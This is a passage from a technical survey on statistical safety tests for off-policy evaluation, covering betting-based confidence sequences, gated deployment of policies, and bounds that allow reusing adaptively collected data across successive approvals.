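The case for normal approximations is that valid finite-sample bounds can require far more data. Zhang and colleagues included a test based on the self-normalized bound of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues and found that it had very low power. With 625 trials split evenly between two actions, a noise scale of 1 and a nominal error rate of 5 percent, the normal test reports a difference if the averages are at least 0.16 apart. The self-normalized test's formula requires a gap of 0.43, which is larger than the true difference of 0.25 in their power simulations. To lower its cutoff to 0.16, the self-normalized test would need more than eight times as many trials.

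Part of this gap comes from guaranteeing validity at every sample size, which an operator with a single planned test does not need. In the example with Freedman's inequality and 2000 trajectories, the limit of 114 is about 2.55 times the square root of the sample size, compared with 1.645 for a normal bound with the same variance limit. Freedman's inequality therefore needs about 2.4 times as much data for the same precision. The normal method can also estimate the variance instead of assuming the worst case, which often narrows its interval further.

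In exchange, its error rate is guaranteed only as the sample size grows to infinity, and an operator cannot tell from the theorems how large a sample is enough. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations with 25 observations per batch, a competing estimator stabilized with evaluation weights gave too many false alarms until the sample reached about 500 observations.

Rare harm is a more serious problem. For the earlier candidate that does harm in one situation out of 200, 95 percent of logs with 2000 trajectories contain no harm, so the normal upper bound for those logs is zero. Variance-stabilizing weights do not change this bound, because the behavior policy never changed and all trajectories have equal weight.

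The guarantee also applies to one sample size chosen beforehand, and Hadad and colleagues recommend their method for that case. For operators who want to choose when to stop, they recommend confidence sequences, which hold at all sample sizes. Confidence sequences for the plain average do not need the action probabilities either, but they require a known range for the outcomes or a limit on their variance.

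### Finite-sample error without an interval

Lee and Ma (2024), in *Off-policy estimation with adaptively collected data*, derive a bound for finite samples, but on the mean squared error instead of the error probability. They study the average of the scores without evaluation weights in the contextual setting. Its mean squared error is at most

$$\frac1n\big(v_*^2 + \text{average weighted error of the predictions}\big).$$

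$v_*^2/n$ is the variance that would remain if the predictions were perfect. The second term averages the predictions' squared errors, each multiplied by the squared importance weight, so accuracy matters most for actions that the candidate takes much more often than the behavior policy does.

With independent data, analysts usually obtain the predictions by cross-fitting, which divides the data into parts and predicts the outcomes in each part with a model trained on the others. On adaptively collected data, this would train models on later trajectories, whose behavior policies may already reflect the outcome being predicted. Lee and Ma instead use online learning, which updates the model after each observation and predicts the next one. If the model's cumulative loss stays close to that of the best model in its class, the second term stays close to what that class can achieve. They also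 prove a matching lower bound on the error for large samples.

A mean squared error gives only a rough safety test. The score average is unbiased, so for any distribution, Cantelli's inequality gives a probability of at most 5 percent that it exceeds the true value by 4.36 standard deviations or more. With 2000 trajectories and a variance of at most 20 per term, this gives a radius of 0.436, while Freedman's inequality gives 0.255. The bound of Lee and Ma is therefore more useful for choosing a prediction method than for approving a policy.

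### Inference when the candidate is also learned

The methods so far evaluate a candidate that was fixed before the data came in. Whitehouse and colleagues, in a paper dated October 5, 2026, ask whether looking for a new policy is worthwhile at all. Their target is the *value of policy improvement*,

$$\theta = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} v(\pi) - v(q),$$

where $\Pi$ is a given class of policies and $q$ is a baseline, such as giving nobody the treatment. If an upper confidence bound on $\theta$ is below the cost of developing a new policy, the operator can save the effort.

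Choosing the best policy on the full log and evaluating it on the same log works in large samples of independent data if one policy is clearly best. If several policies tie, as when some patients respond equally to treatment and no treatment, the error is no longer normal. The new estimator avoids this by moving through the log in order:

1. Fit a policy to all data before the next trajectory, with less weight on data from periods of little exploration.
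2. Evaluate this policy on the next trajectory with importance weights, and subtract the estimate for the baseline.
3. Add the trajectory to the training data and repeat.

The candidate policy changes, but it depends only on data collected before the trajectory that evaluates it, so its importance-weighted return has the right conditional mean. The terms estimate the values of successive learned policies, which may be lower than the best policy's value. Whitehouse and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, this gap shrinks faster than the standard error, even if the best policy is not unique. Their intervals are valid in the limit for any exponent $\alpha$ below 1, so exploration can decrease faster than in the contextual results from 2021.

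In most of their simulations, the intervals reached their nominal coverage and were narrower than the alternatives. They also reanalyzed an adaptive experiment on job assistance for refugees in Jordan. Their estimates were generally more cautious than those of the original analysis, which had assumed a unique best policy, but both analyses found that personalized assistance improved employment among Syrian refugees.

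A lower confidence bound on $\theta$ supports the claim that the class contains a policy better than the baseline by a certain amount. It does not replace a safety test, because the policy that the operator deploys may be worse than the best one in the class. To approve that policy, the operator needs a bound on its own value, computed from trajectories not used to select it.

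## Tests valid at every sample size, 2020 to 2024

The normal intervals for adaptively collected data hold at one sample size, which the operator has to choose before the first trajectory. A *confidence sequence* is a sequence of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$ that contains the true value at all sample sizes at once with a stated probability. An ordinary interval guarantees

$$P(v(\pi) \in C_n) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for each } n,$$

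whereas a confidence sequence guarantees

$$P(v(\pi) \in C_n \text{ for all } n) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

If an operator keeps checking ordinary 95 percent intervals, at least one will eventually miss the true value in most runs. With a 95 percent confidence sequence, every interval contains the true value in 95 percent of runs. The operator can therefore check after every trajectory, stop for any reason based on what has already happened, and use the latest interval. They can also intersect all the intervals so far, because a value that was ruled out once can stay ruled out.

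Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins published confidence sequences in 1967. These are valid at every sample size, as are bounds from the method of mixtures. Since 2020, a construction based on betting has made confidence sequences much narrower for bounded and importance-weighted data.

### Betting against a value

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, set up one game for every possible value $v$. In each game, a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the claim that the true value is $v$. Before each trajectory she chooses a bet $\lambda_i$, and the weighted return $X_i$ then multiplies her wealth by $1+\lambda_i(X_i-v)$. After $n$ trajectories, her wealth is

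$$K_n(v) = \prod_{i=1}^n \big(1+\lambda_i(X_i-v)\big).$$

The bet must be predictable and small enough that the wealth can never become negative.

If $v$ is the true value, $X_i - v$ has conditional mean zero, so each factor has conditional mean 1. No betting strategy can make money on average, and by Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The operator rejects every $v$ whose game has reached $1/\alpha$, and the remaining values form a confidence sequence. This tests infinitely many values at once but needs no correction for their number, because the sequence misses the true value only if the game against that value reaches $1/\alpha$.

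To test performance, the operator plays only the game against the limit $v_0$ and never places a negative bet. If the candidate's true value is $v_0$ or less, each factor multiplying the wealth has a conditional mean of at most 1. The operator approves the candidate when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, so the probability of ever approving an unsafe candidate is at most $\alpha$.

The processes behind Hoeffding's and Freedman's bounds can also be read as a gambler's wealth, but the gambler usually plays at unfavorable odds because the correction $c_i$ is larger than needed. The betting product is exactly fair. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that, for quantities between 0 and 1, every nonnegative martingale that starts at 1 and is valid for all sequences with conditional mean $v$ has this product form. Near-optimality results followed, and *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for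 bounded means* (2023) notes that Hoeffding's and Bernstein's intervals are special cases of betting.

The guarantee also holds against an adversary. In the game Waudby-Smith and Ramdas describe, the adversary commits to a mean and then, in every round, sees the gambler's bet before picking any distribution with that mean. An approval loop is a less adversarial case, since a new behavior policy changes the distribution of the weighted returns but not their mean.

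### A bet across an approval

Suppose a candidate policy always takes action A, and the operator tests the value $v=0.5$ with a constant bet of 0.5. At first the behavior policy takes A with probability 0.5, so a success with A gives a weighted return of 2. Later the system approves a policy that takes A with probability 0.8, and a success with A then gives a weighted return of 1.25. A failure, or any other action, gives zero in both phases.

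| Probability of A | Factor after a success of A | Factor otherwise | Expected factor if A succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1+0.5\cdot1.5 = 1.75$ | 0.75 | $0.25\cdot1.75+0.75\cdot0.75 = 1$ |
| 0.8 | $1+0.5\cdot0.75 = 1.375$ | 0.75 | $0.4\cdot1.375+0.6\cdot0.75 = 1$ |

The game is fair in both phases, so the approval may depend in any way on the results of the first phase. If A actually succeeds 70 percent of the time, a typical first phase of 60 trajectories contains 21 successes of A and raises the wealth to $1.75^{21}\cdot0.75^{39} \approx 1.7$. A typical second phase of 50 trajectories contains 28 successes and multiplies the wealth by $1.375^{28}\cdot0.75^{22} \approx 13.3$. The final wealth is about 22.6, which is above 20, so the operator can reject $v=0.5$ at an error probability of 0.05.

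The bet of 0.5 works much better in the second phase. At a success rate of 0.7, the logarithm of the wealth grows fastest with a bet of about 0.27 before the approval and 0.53 after it. The second bet is larger because the weighted returns vary less under the new policy. With these bets, the wealth takes about 121 trajectories to reach 20 under the old policy and 58 under the new one.

The true success rate is unknown, so Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend setting the bet from an estimate of the variance based on earlier data. For a confidence sequence, they use

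$$\lambda_i = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\alpha)}{\hat\sigma_{i-1}^2\, i\,\ln(i+1)}},$$

capped at one half or three quarters of the largest permitted bet. For two-sided intervals, they split the initial wealth between a gambler who bets on high returns and one who bets on low returns. A poor variance estimate makes the intervals wider but does not affect their validity.

The betting test also stays valid in the earlier example, where a well-timed deployment invalidated Maurer and Pontil's bound. After deployment in that example, every weighted return is exactly 0.5, so each later round of the game against 0.5 multiplies the wealth by 1. Deploying when the wealth is favorable, and so freezing it there, does not invalidate the test, because the threshold already accounts for every possible deployment time.

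### Bets that follow the maximum weight

A bet on high returns loses most when the weighted return is zero, so the bet must stay below $1/v$. A large weighted return can only increase the gambler's wealth, so a lower bound on performance needs no limit on the importance weights.

A gambler who bets on low returns loses when a large weight occurs. If the weighted return cannot exceed $b_i$, her bet can be at most $1/(b_i-v)$. In the example, this limit is 0.67 before the approval and 1.33 after it. If a later policy took A with probability 0.05, the limit would fall to 0.051. The operator knows $b_i$ before the trajectory and can adjust the bet to the current maximum weight, so the random ranges that required a budget or a mixture in Hoeffding's formula need no separate treatment. The earlier gambler, who multiplied her stake by 20 after each failure, could not do so here because a gambler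 can never stake more than she owns.

For an upper bound on harm, the operator can avoid that limit by weighting the absence of harm, as with the capped bound. Suppose the harm limit is 0.1 and the candidate always does harm in one situation out of 200 and never elsewhere. The operator tests whether the harmlessness is 0.9, again with a bet of 0.5. An ordinary trajectory has a weighted harmlessness of 1 and multiplies the wealth by 1.05. One with the rare situation usually has a weighted harmlessness of 0 and multiplies the wealth by 0.55. If the rare situation does not occur, the wealth passes 20 after 62 trajectories, and the operator can approve the candidate immediately.

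The operator can also collect all 2000 trajectories and find the smallest harm rate that the data rule out. With ten rare situations in the log and the same constant bet, the upper bound on harm is just under 0.010. The capped bound of Thomas and colleagues gave 0.014 and was valid only for independent data at one sample size.

### An empirical Bernstein bound for martingales

The betting bound has no closed formula, so a computer has to search for the values of $v$ that are not rejected. A slightly weaker version does have one, and it replaces Maurer and Pontil's bound in an approval loop.

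The derivation reuses the inequality behind the bound based on observed squares, $\exp(\lambda x-\psi(\lambda)x^2) \le 1+\lambda x$ for $x \ge -1$ and $0 \le \lambda < 1$, with $\psi(\lambda) = -\ln(1-\lambda)-\lambda$. That bound measured each square from the unknown value $v(\pi)$. The new step, which Waudby-Smith and Ramdas credit to Howard and colleagues, measures it from a prediction instead. Let $m_{i-1}$ be the average of the weighted returns before trajectory $i$, capped at 1. It is predictable, and $X_i-m_{i-1}$ is at least $-1$ because $X_i$ is never negative. Write $v$ for the true value, set $x = X_i-m_{i-1}$ and take the conditional mean:

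$$E\big[e^{\lambda_i(X_i-v)-\psi(\lambda_i)(X_i-m_{i-1})^2} \mid H_{i-1}\big] \le e^{\lambda_i(m_{i-1}-v)}\big(1+\lambda_i(v-m_{i-1})\big) \le 1.$$

The last step uses $1+y \le e^y$ with $y = \lambda_i(v-m_{i-1})$. The product of these exponentials is therefore a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, for all $n$ at once,

$$v(\pi) \ge \frac{\sum_{i=1}^n \lambda_iX_i-\ln(1/\alpha)-\sum_{i=1}^n\psi(\lambda_i)(X_i-m_{i-1})^2}{\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i}.$$

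This proof includes the observed squares in the supermartingale itself, so the bound holds whatever their sum. Maurer and Pontil's proof instead compares the sample variance with a fixed expected value.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas proved the formula for quantities between 0 and 1. Waudby-Smith and colleagues then noticed that the proof only requires $X_i-m_{i-1} \ge -1$, and extended the formula to weighted returns with no upper limit.

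### What the new bound costs in width

When the sample size $n$ is fixed in advance, the new bound is as tight in large samples as if the variance were known. For independent data between 0 and 1 with standard deviation $\sigma$, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show that the radius of their two-sided interval approaches $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2/\alpha)/n}$. Maurer and Pontil's formula has $\ln(4/\alpha)$ in place of $\ln(2/\alpha)$, which makes it about 9 percent wider at $\alpha = 0.05$.

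The gain is larger with importance weights because the one-sided bound contains no term for the maximum weight. In the earlier example, the weighted return is 20 with probability 0.025 and zero otherwise. With 2000 trajectories and an error probability of 0.05, an operator who knows only that the variance is at most 20 can fix $\lambda = 0.0122$ in advance. The radius is then typically about 0.18, compared with 0.255 from Freedman's inequality and 0.28 from Maurer and Pontil's.

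The cost appears at other sample sizes. If the operator tunes a constant bet to a planned size $n^*$, the radius at size $n$ is wider than that of a bound planned for $n$ by a factor of about

$$\frac12\Big(\sqrt{n^*/n}+\sqrt{n/n^*}\Big).$$

This factor is 1.25 if the operator stops at either a quarter or four times the planned size, and about 5 at a hundred times. A constant bet therefore gives good bounds over a wide range of sample sizes, but its radius never shrinks below half its value at $n^*$.

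For the intervals to shrink to a point, the bets must become smaller over time, but not too quickly. According to Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, bets that decrease like $1/i$ give a radius that shrinks far too slowly, at order $1/\ln n$. Bets that decrease like $1/\sqrt{i\ln i}$ give a radius of roughly $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$, so validity at every sample size widens the intervals by a slowly growing factor of about $\sqrt{\ln n}$. Other strategies reach the best possible rate, $\sqrt{\ln\ln n/n}$, but their intervals can be wider at realistic sample sizes.

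In simulations by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, the full betting method gave narrower intervals than the closed formula when the data had low variance and were asymmetric. For fair coin tosses, its intervals were about as wide as those from the other methods. The closed formula matched an older empirical Bernstein sequence based on mixtures and was more than 500 times as fast to compute.

### Gated deployment

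Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, used betting to decide when to replace one policy with another. In *gated deployment*, the candidate policy stays in staging while the running policy serves users and collects data. The system maintains a confidence sequence for the candidate's value minus the running policy's. It deploys the candidate if the lower bound rises above zero, discards it if the upper bound falls below zero, and otherwise keeps collecting data.

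Their gambler makes two bets on each trajectory. Let $w_i$ be the importance weight and $r_i$ the reward, so that $X_i = w_ir_i$. Since the weights average 1 when the behavior policy covers the candidate, a bet on $w_i-1$ is fair as well, and the wealth can include both bets:

$$K_n(v) = \prod_{i=1}^n\big(1+\kappa_i(w_i-1)+\lambda_i(w_ir_i-v)\big).$$

The second bet has an expected gain of zero, but it can reduce noise. If a log contains the candidate's preferred action unusually often, the averages of $w_i$ and $w_ir_i$ are both too high, and opposite bets on them offset this error. Setting $\kappa_i = -v\lambda_i$ turns each factor into $1+\lambda_iw_i(r_i-v)$, so trajectories with weight zero no longer change the wealth. The same rearrangement gave a martingale bound for weighted importance sampling.

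In the example where the behavior policy takes A half the time and A succeeds with probability 0.7, the best pair of constant bets needs about 73 trajectories to reject 0.5, compared with 121 for the best single bet. But the two-bet gambler can lose a lot when a large weight coincides with a low reward, so the operator must know an upper limit $w_{\max}$ on the weights. Karampatziakis and colleagues choose bets that keep the wealth nonnegative at the four combinations of weight 0 or $w_{\max}$ and reward 0 or 1. This keeps the wealth nonnegative for all weights and rewards in between, because the factor is linear in $w$ at a fixed reward and linear in the reward at a fixed $w$.

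For the gate, the second outcome becomes the difference between the weighted reward and the plain reward. The plain reward has the running policy's value as its mean, since that policy collected the data. With $\Delta$ for a possible difference in value, the wealth is

$$\prod_{i=1}^n\big(1+\kappa_i(w_i-1)+\lambda_i(w_ir_i-r_i-\Delta)\big).$$

Karampatziakis and colleagues tested the gate on mnist8m, a large set of images of handwritten digits. A policy takes an image and outputs a digit, and the reward is 1 if the digit is correct. The running policy was a linear classifier, and the candidate was a more flexible classifier that used 1000 random features of each image. Both were trained on the first million images. During data collection, the system chose each digit with a probability of at least 0.01, so no weight could exceed 100.

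The candidate was better by about 0.17. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and the confidence sequence averaged over five runs of 10,000 images, the lower bound rose above zero after 657 images. An ordinary A/B test, which runs both policies side by side and also used a betting confidence sequence, needed 440 images, 220 for each policy. The gate needed about 50% more images, but it never ran the candidate before approving it. If the candidate had been the worse policy, the A/B test would have exposed about 220 users to it.

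In 1000 simulated data sets of 100,000 observations each, with weights of up to 100, the coverage of the two-bet sequence approached the nominal 95 percent from above, whereas the single-bet version covered the true value more often than necessary. Choosing the bets with a quadratic approximation to the logarithm of the wealth took 32 seconds for 500,000 observations, while exact optimization took more than four hours.

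The theorem behind the gate assumes independent, identically distributed data from one fixed behavior policy. This covers a single gate, because the running policy stays in place until the decision. It also covers a series of gates if each uses only data collected since the latest replacement and a candidate fixed before that collection began, because one can then condition on everything earlier. But if an operator also includes older data in the test, the data come from several policies, each chosen because of earlier results, and the theorem does not apply.

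### Behavior policies that depend on the history

Waudby-Smith and colleagues removed this restriction. They require only that the behavior policy is predictable and that the candidate policy's value, given the history, stays the same.

| | Gated deployment, two bets | Later betting bound |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior policy | one fixed policy | may change with the history |
| Situations and rewards | independent, identically distributed | may depend on earlier situations if the candidate's conditional value is constant |
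| Maximum weight | known and finite | may be unknown or infinite |
| Rewards | between 0 and 1 | between 0 and 1 |
| Coverage and known action probabilities | required | required |

They illustrate the point about weights with a trial that gives a new treatment to one patient in five, but to only one in 1000 in a small high-risk group. Almost all treated patients have a weight of 5, so a bound that scales with the maximum weight of 1000 would be needlessly wide. Their bound depends on the observed variation instead.

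The estimator also uses a model that predicts rewards. Let $\hat r_i(a)$ be the predicted reward of action $a$ in the current situation, fitted only to earlier data, and let $w_i(a)$ be the weight of that action. They cap the prediction at $k_i/w_i(a)$, where $k_i \ge 0$ is a predictable setting. With $c_i(a)$ for the smaller of the prediction and this cap, and $a_i$ for the action taken, the score is

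$$\phi_i = w_i\big(r_i-c_i(a_i)\big)+\sum_a\pi(a)\,c_i(a).$$

Without the cap, this is the score Hadad and colleagues use, extended to policies that depend on the situation. The score's conditional mean is $v(\pi)$ with or without the cap. When $k_i = 0$, the score is the plain weighted reward.

The cap is needed because an uncapped prediction can make the score very negative, and the gambler would then have to limit her bets according to the largest possible weight. With the cap, the score never falls below $-k_i$. The lower bound at time $n$ is the smallest value $v$ for which

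$$\prod_{i=1}^n\big(1+\lambda_i(v)(\phi_i-v)\big) < \frac1\alpha, \qquad 0 \le \lambda_i(v) < \frac{1}{v+k_i},$$

and it holds at all sample sizes at once with probability at least $1-\alpha$. For an upper bound, they apply the same method to $1-r_i$.

A larger $k_i$ can reduce variance, but it also lowers the largest permitted bet. Suppose A succeeds with probability 0.7, the behavior policy takes it half the time, and the model predicts 0.7. The plain weighted reward has variance 0.91. With $k_i = 1.4$, the cap leaves the prediction unchanged and the variance falls to 0.42, but the largest permitted bet against $v=0.5$ falls from 2 to about 0.53. This makes little difference in long runs, where good bets are small, but it can widen the bound in short ones. In simulations by Waudby-Smith and colleagues with easily predictable rewards, larger values of $k_i$ gave wider intervals at first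 and narrower ones later.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues also compared the widths of 90 percent intervals at fixed sample sizes, though they call the comparison "by no means comprehensive". The betting interval was the narrowest, followed by the closed-formula interval, and both were clearly narrower than the 2015 interval of Thomas and colleagues. The comparison did not measure error rates in an approval loop, where validity comes from the proof.

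The same approach can compare any two policies without a limit on the weights. Let $w_i^{(1)}$ and $w_i^{(2)}$ be the weights for policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and define

$$\theta_i = w_i^{(1)}r_i-\big(1-w_i^{(2)}(1-r_i)\big).$$

This quantity, $\theta_i$, has conditional mean $v(\pi_1)-v(\pi_2)$ and never falls below $-1$. To test whether $\pi_1$ is better, the gambler multiplies her wealth by $1+\lambda_i\theta_i/2$, with $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 1. A gate can compare each new candidate with the original policy even after other policies have replaced it, provided the policies now running still cover the original one.

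### When the value drifts

The betting product requires the candidate's value to stay constant. In one simulation by Waudby-Smith and colleagues, the value changed abruptly after 1000 observations, and the betting sequence then failed to contain the average value so far. The product depends on each past value separately, so it can't be computed from their average alone.

The empirical Bernstein supermartingale avoids this problem if the bet $\lambda$ is constant. Its exponent then contains $\lambda\sum_i(X_i-v_i)$, where $v_i$ is the value at trajectory $i$, and this sum depends on the $v_i$ only through their average. Waudby-Smith and colleagues average over constant bets with the method of mixtures and obtain a confidence sequence for the average value so far, no matter how it changes. If the bets varied between trajectories, the closed formula would cover a weighted average, with more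 weight on trajectories with larger bets.

A lower bound on the past average is weak evidence about the future if conditions have recently worsened. An operator who expects drift can start a new test on recent data, but the sample will be smaller.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues also derive confidence bands for the whole distribution of rewards under the candidate. The bands hold for all quantiles and all sample sizes at once, and do not require bounded rewards. They allow safety tests on bad outcomes instead of averages, for example on the reward that the candidate falls below in 5 percent of cases.

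They name tasks in which actions affect later situations as an open problem. The simple betting bound still applies to separate trajectories with several steps, although their weights can be enormous. A process that never restarts cannot be divided into such trajectories.

### The candidate must come before its test data

A confidence sequence remains valid when the behavior policy, the sample size, the bets and the reward model depend on past data. The data that influenced the candidate $\pi$ cannot also be used to test it, because each factor has conditional mean 1 only if the history before its trajectory already determines $\pi$.

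In the earlier example of the leak in Daedalus2, two old trajectories influence the second candidate, whose true value is 0.5. If the operator tests this candidate against 0.5 on the same two trajectories, with a bet of 0.5, the expected wealth is about 1.34 instead of 1. The game now favors the gambler, so Ville's inequality no longer applies.

The remedy in the betting framework is to bet nothing on trajectories collected before the operator fixes the candidate. The wealth stays at 1 until then, and the test makes full use of every later trajectory but gets no evidence from the older data.

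The operator can still use the old data if the candidate comes from a list that the operator wrote before collecting the first trajectory. With 1000 policies on the list, raising the threshold from 20 to 20,000 keeps the probability of any false approval at 5 percent. In large samples, the higher threshold makes the radius about 1.8 times as large.

A less strict goal is to limit the expected share of unsafe policies among those approved to $\alpha$. Waudby-Smith and colleagues point to a procedure by Wang and Ramdas that does this even when all the tests use the same log. It requires only that each unsafe policy's wealth have a mean of at most 1. With $J$ policies, the operator finds the largest $k$ for which at least $k$ policies have a wealth of at least $J/(\alpha k)$, then approves the $k$ policies with the most wealth. If $\alpha = 0.05$ and 50 of 1000 policies are approved, the threshold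 is 400.

A search that builds its candidate policy from the log is not limited to a short list of policies. Waudby-Smith and colleagues say that finding practical bounds that hold for an entire family of policies at once is another open problem.

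## Reusing data across long sequences of deployments, 2021 to 2026

A system in service for years may go through dozens of approvals. If every test needs fresh trajectories, most of the log goes unused. But the next candidate usually descends from the last approved policy, which passed because of the trajectories collected before its approval. Can the operator use those trajectories again to test the descendant?

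A bound for one fixed candidate policy does not justify reusing old data to test a candidate that the data helped to choose. Two solutions are to prove a bound that covers every policy the search could propose, and to control which data the search can use.

### A bound for a whole class of policies

Let $\Pi$ be a finite class that contains every candidate the search could propose, written down before the first trajectory. For a single fixed policy, the martingale bounds give a radius $r(\delta)$ such that the average weighted return $\bar X(\pi)$ exceeds the true value by $r(\delta)$ or more with probability at most $\delta$. Giving each policy an equal share of the error probability leads to

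$$P\big(\bar X(\pi)-v(\pi)\ge r(\delta/|\Pi|)\ \text{ for some } \pi\in\Pi\big)\le\sum_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac{\delta}{|\Pi|}=\delta.$$

In all other runs, no policy in the class has an estimated performance that exceeds its true performance by more than the radius. This holds however the search picks its candidate, even if the test used the same data to approve the candidate's predecessor. The leak in Daedalus2 becomes harmless because the bound covers every candidate the leak could lead the search to pick.

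The error probability enters the exponential bounds through $\ln(1/\delta)$, so the price of the class is an extra $\ln|\Pi|$ in that place. With 2000 trajectories, weights of at most 20 and $\delta=0.05$, a class of 1000 policies raises Freedman's radius from 0.255 to 0.48. In large samples, the number of trajectories needed for a given radius grows in proportion to $\ln|\Pi|+\ln(1/\delta)$:

| Class | Logarithm of its size | Trajectories needed, compared with one fixed candidate |
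|---|---|---|
| A list of 1000 policies | 6.9 | 3.3 times |
| Every deterministic policy for 50 situations and 4 actions | 69 | 24 times |
| Every network with 10,000 parameters of 32 bits each | 222,000 | 74,000 times |

The last column also shows when reuse is worthwhile. If all batches have the same size and similar weights, a log of four batches gives a tighter bound for the list of 1000 policies than one fresh batch gives for a fixed candidate. The 50 situations require 25 batches, and the network requires too many for reuse to be practical.

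In a long sequence of deployments, the class bound also lets a single $\delta$ cover every test the system will ever run, provided the operator uses a confidence sequence for each policy. With fresh batches, the operator has to divide $\delta$ among the tests.

### Infinite classes and unequal coverage

Counting every policy makes the bound looser than necessary when many of them behave alike on the data. For example, there are infinitely many rules of the form "treat the patient if their blood pressure is above $c$", but on 2000 patients they produce only 2001 different lists of decisions, and the logarithm of 2001 is 7.6. The *Natarajan dimension* extends this kind of counting to any number of actions. For a class of policies of dimension $d$ with $K$ actions, the logarithm of the number of different lists on $n$ situations is at most about $d\ln(nK^2)$.

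These lists depend on the recorded situations, so a union bound over them needs an additional argument. The standard argument swaps recorded observations with those from an independent second sample, but in an approval loop, swapping them would change the later behavior policies. A martingale version instead draws a substitute for each observation from the same behavior policy, given the actual history. This usually loosens the bound by constant factors.

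Ying Jin and colleagues proved a bound of this type for contextual bandits in a 2022 paper on policy learning "without" overlap. The bound, which they call a generalized empirical Bernstein inequality, covers adaptively collected data. It multiplies a factor for the size of the policy class by a measure of each policy's variation. This measure combines the observed squares of the policy's importance weights with their second and fourth moments, computed from the known action probabilities.

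The separate widths matter because a class usually contains policies that the data cover badly. Suppose the mean square of the weights is 2 for one policy and 200 for another. A bound with one radius for the whole class must allow for 200, so it is ten times as wide as necessary for the first policy. With separate widths, the operator can search for the policy with the highest lower bound and get its guarantee from the same data, without a test set.

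In 2025, Samuel Girard, Aurélien Bibaut and Houssam Zenati proved a related result for a system that updates its policy after every round. Their self-normalized maximal inequality bounds the martingales of all policies in a class at once, each in terms of its own observed variance. They use it to analyze a learner that minimizes a clipped importance-weighted loss plus a variance penalty. Both results mainly show how fast a learned policy approaches the best one in its class. Constant factors hardly matter for that purpose, but they determine whether any candidate passes a safety test.

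Some kinds of data reuse remain a problem even with a bound over a class. *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (Haußmann, Çelikok and Kandemir, 2026) studies a method that uses repeated regression to predict the total future reward after an action. The target of each regression is the observed reward plus the previous round's prediction for the next situation. With fresh data, the history determines the previous prediction, so the noise in the target has mean zero and a martingale bound holds for every function in the class.

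If the learner replays old transitions, the previous prediction already depends on their noise, and the mean is no longer zero. Haußmann and colleagues therefore require that each transition enter exactly one regression. They can reuse a single data set of independent samples in all rounds with a bound that holds for every pair of function and target, but their theory does not cover general replay.

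### The tape argument

Importance weighting of whole trajectories does not use the fact that many trajectories pass through the same situations. If there are few situations and actions, the operator can instead count how often each action in each situation leads to each next situation, build a model of the environment from these frequencies and compute the candidate's value in the model. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* (Madhow, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) analyzes this estimator for data in which each behavior policy may depend on all earlier trajectories.

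Their proof replaces the environment with a machine that has one tape for every combination of step, situation and action. Each tape holds $n$ independent draws of the next situation, all made before the first trajectory. Whenever the system takes an action in a given situation and step, the machine reads the next entry on the matching tape. The resulting data have the same distribution as data from the original environment. The behavior policies affect only how many entries the machine reads from each tape, not what those entries are. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* uses a similar table of outcomes for bandits.

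The entries of a tape are independent, so an ordinary bound for independent data applies to the first $k$ entries for any fixed $k$. But the number of visits depends on the outcomes, so one proves the bound for every $k$ from 1 to $n$, with error probability $\delta/n$ each. The bound then holds for whatever number of visits occurs, with an extra factor of $n$ inside the logarithm.

Conditioning on the observed number of visits would not be enough. In the two-round example, rule R makes a second trial of action A likely after harm, so A caused harm in only one sixth of the runs with exactly one trial, although its true harm rate is one half. The union over visit counts accounts for this distortion.

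Suppose a task has 10 steps, 20 situations and 4 actions, which makes 800 tapes, and the log has 10,000 trajectories. With $\delta=0.05$, the bound for fixed visit counts uses $\ln(800/0.05) \approx 9.7$. The bound for adaptive counts uses $\ln(800\cdot10{,}000/0.05) \approx 18.9$, which makes the radius about 40 percent larger. A confidence sequence for each tape would reduce this increase, since it covers all visit counts at once.

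For a fixed candidate, the main part of the error bound of Madhow and colleagues is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\sum_{h}\sum_{s,a} d_h^{\pi}(s,a)\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_h^2(s,a)}{n_h(s,a)}}.$$

Here $d_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the probability that the candidate is in situation $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and $n_h(s,a)$ is the number of times this pair appears in the log at that step. The variance $\sigma_h^2(s,a)$ measures how much the candidate's later reward depends on which situation comes next. The log therefore needs many visits only to pairs that the candidate visits often and that have high variance.

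A second bound holds for all deterministic policies at once, so a descendant can be tested on the data used to approve its predecessor. This bound is wider because it uses the full number of steps instead of the standard deviation and has an extra factor of the square root of the number of situations. Neither bound is ready for a safety test, since the constants are not explicit and $d_h^{\pi}$ depends on the unknown environment.

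Every relevant tape must also have enough entries in the actual run. Madhow and colleagues show that sufficient exploration on average does not guarantee this. For any estimation method, there is a case where exploration is sufficient on average but the estimate is off by more than 1/2 with probability above 1/4. An approval loop can produce such cases if an unlucky early result makes the system permanently abandon an action.

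They also mention a simpler method, which keeps only the first $N$ transitions of every combination, where $N$ is the smallest visit count. They describe the transitions it keeps as independent given $N$. But $N$ also depends on the outcomes, so this method also needs a union bound over the possible values of $N$.

### How weights grow with the number of steps

Tables are impractical for a robot with continuous positions and speeds, so the operator has to return to importance weights. Suppose that at every step the behavior policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the candidate chooses one of them with probability 0.724. The weight for one step is then 1.447 or 0.553, with mean 1 and mean square 1.2. This holds at each step regardless of what happened earlier, so the mean squares multiply along the trajectory.

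| Steps | Mean square of the weight | Median weight | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | – | 1.447 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 0.33 | 40 |
| 50 | 9,100 | 0.004 | 106 million |

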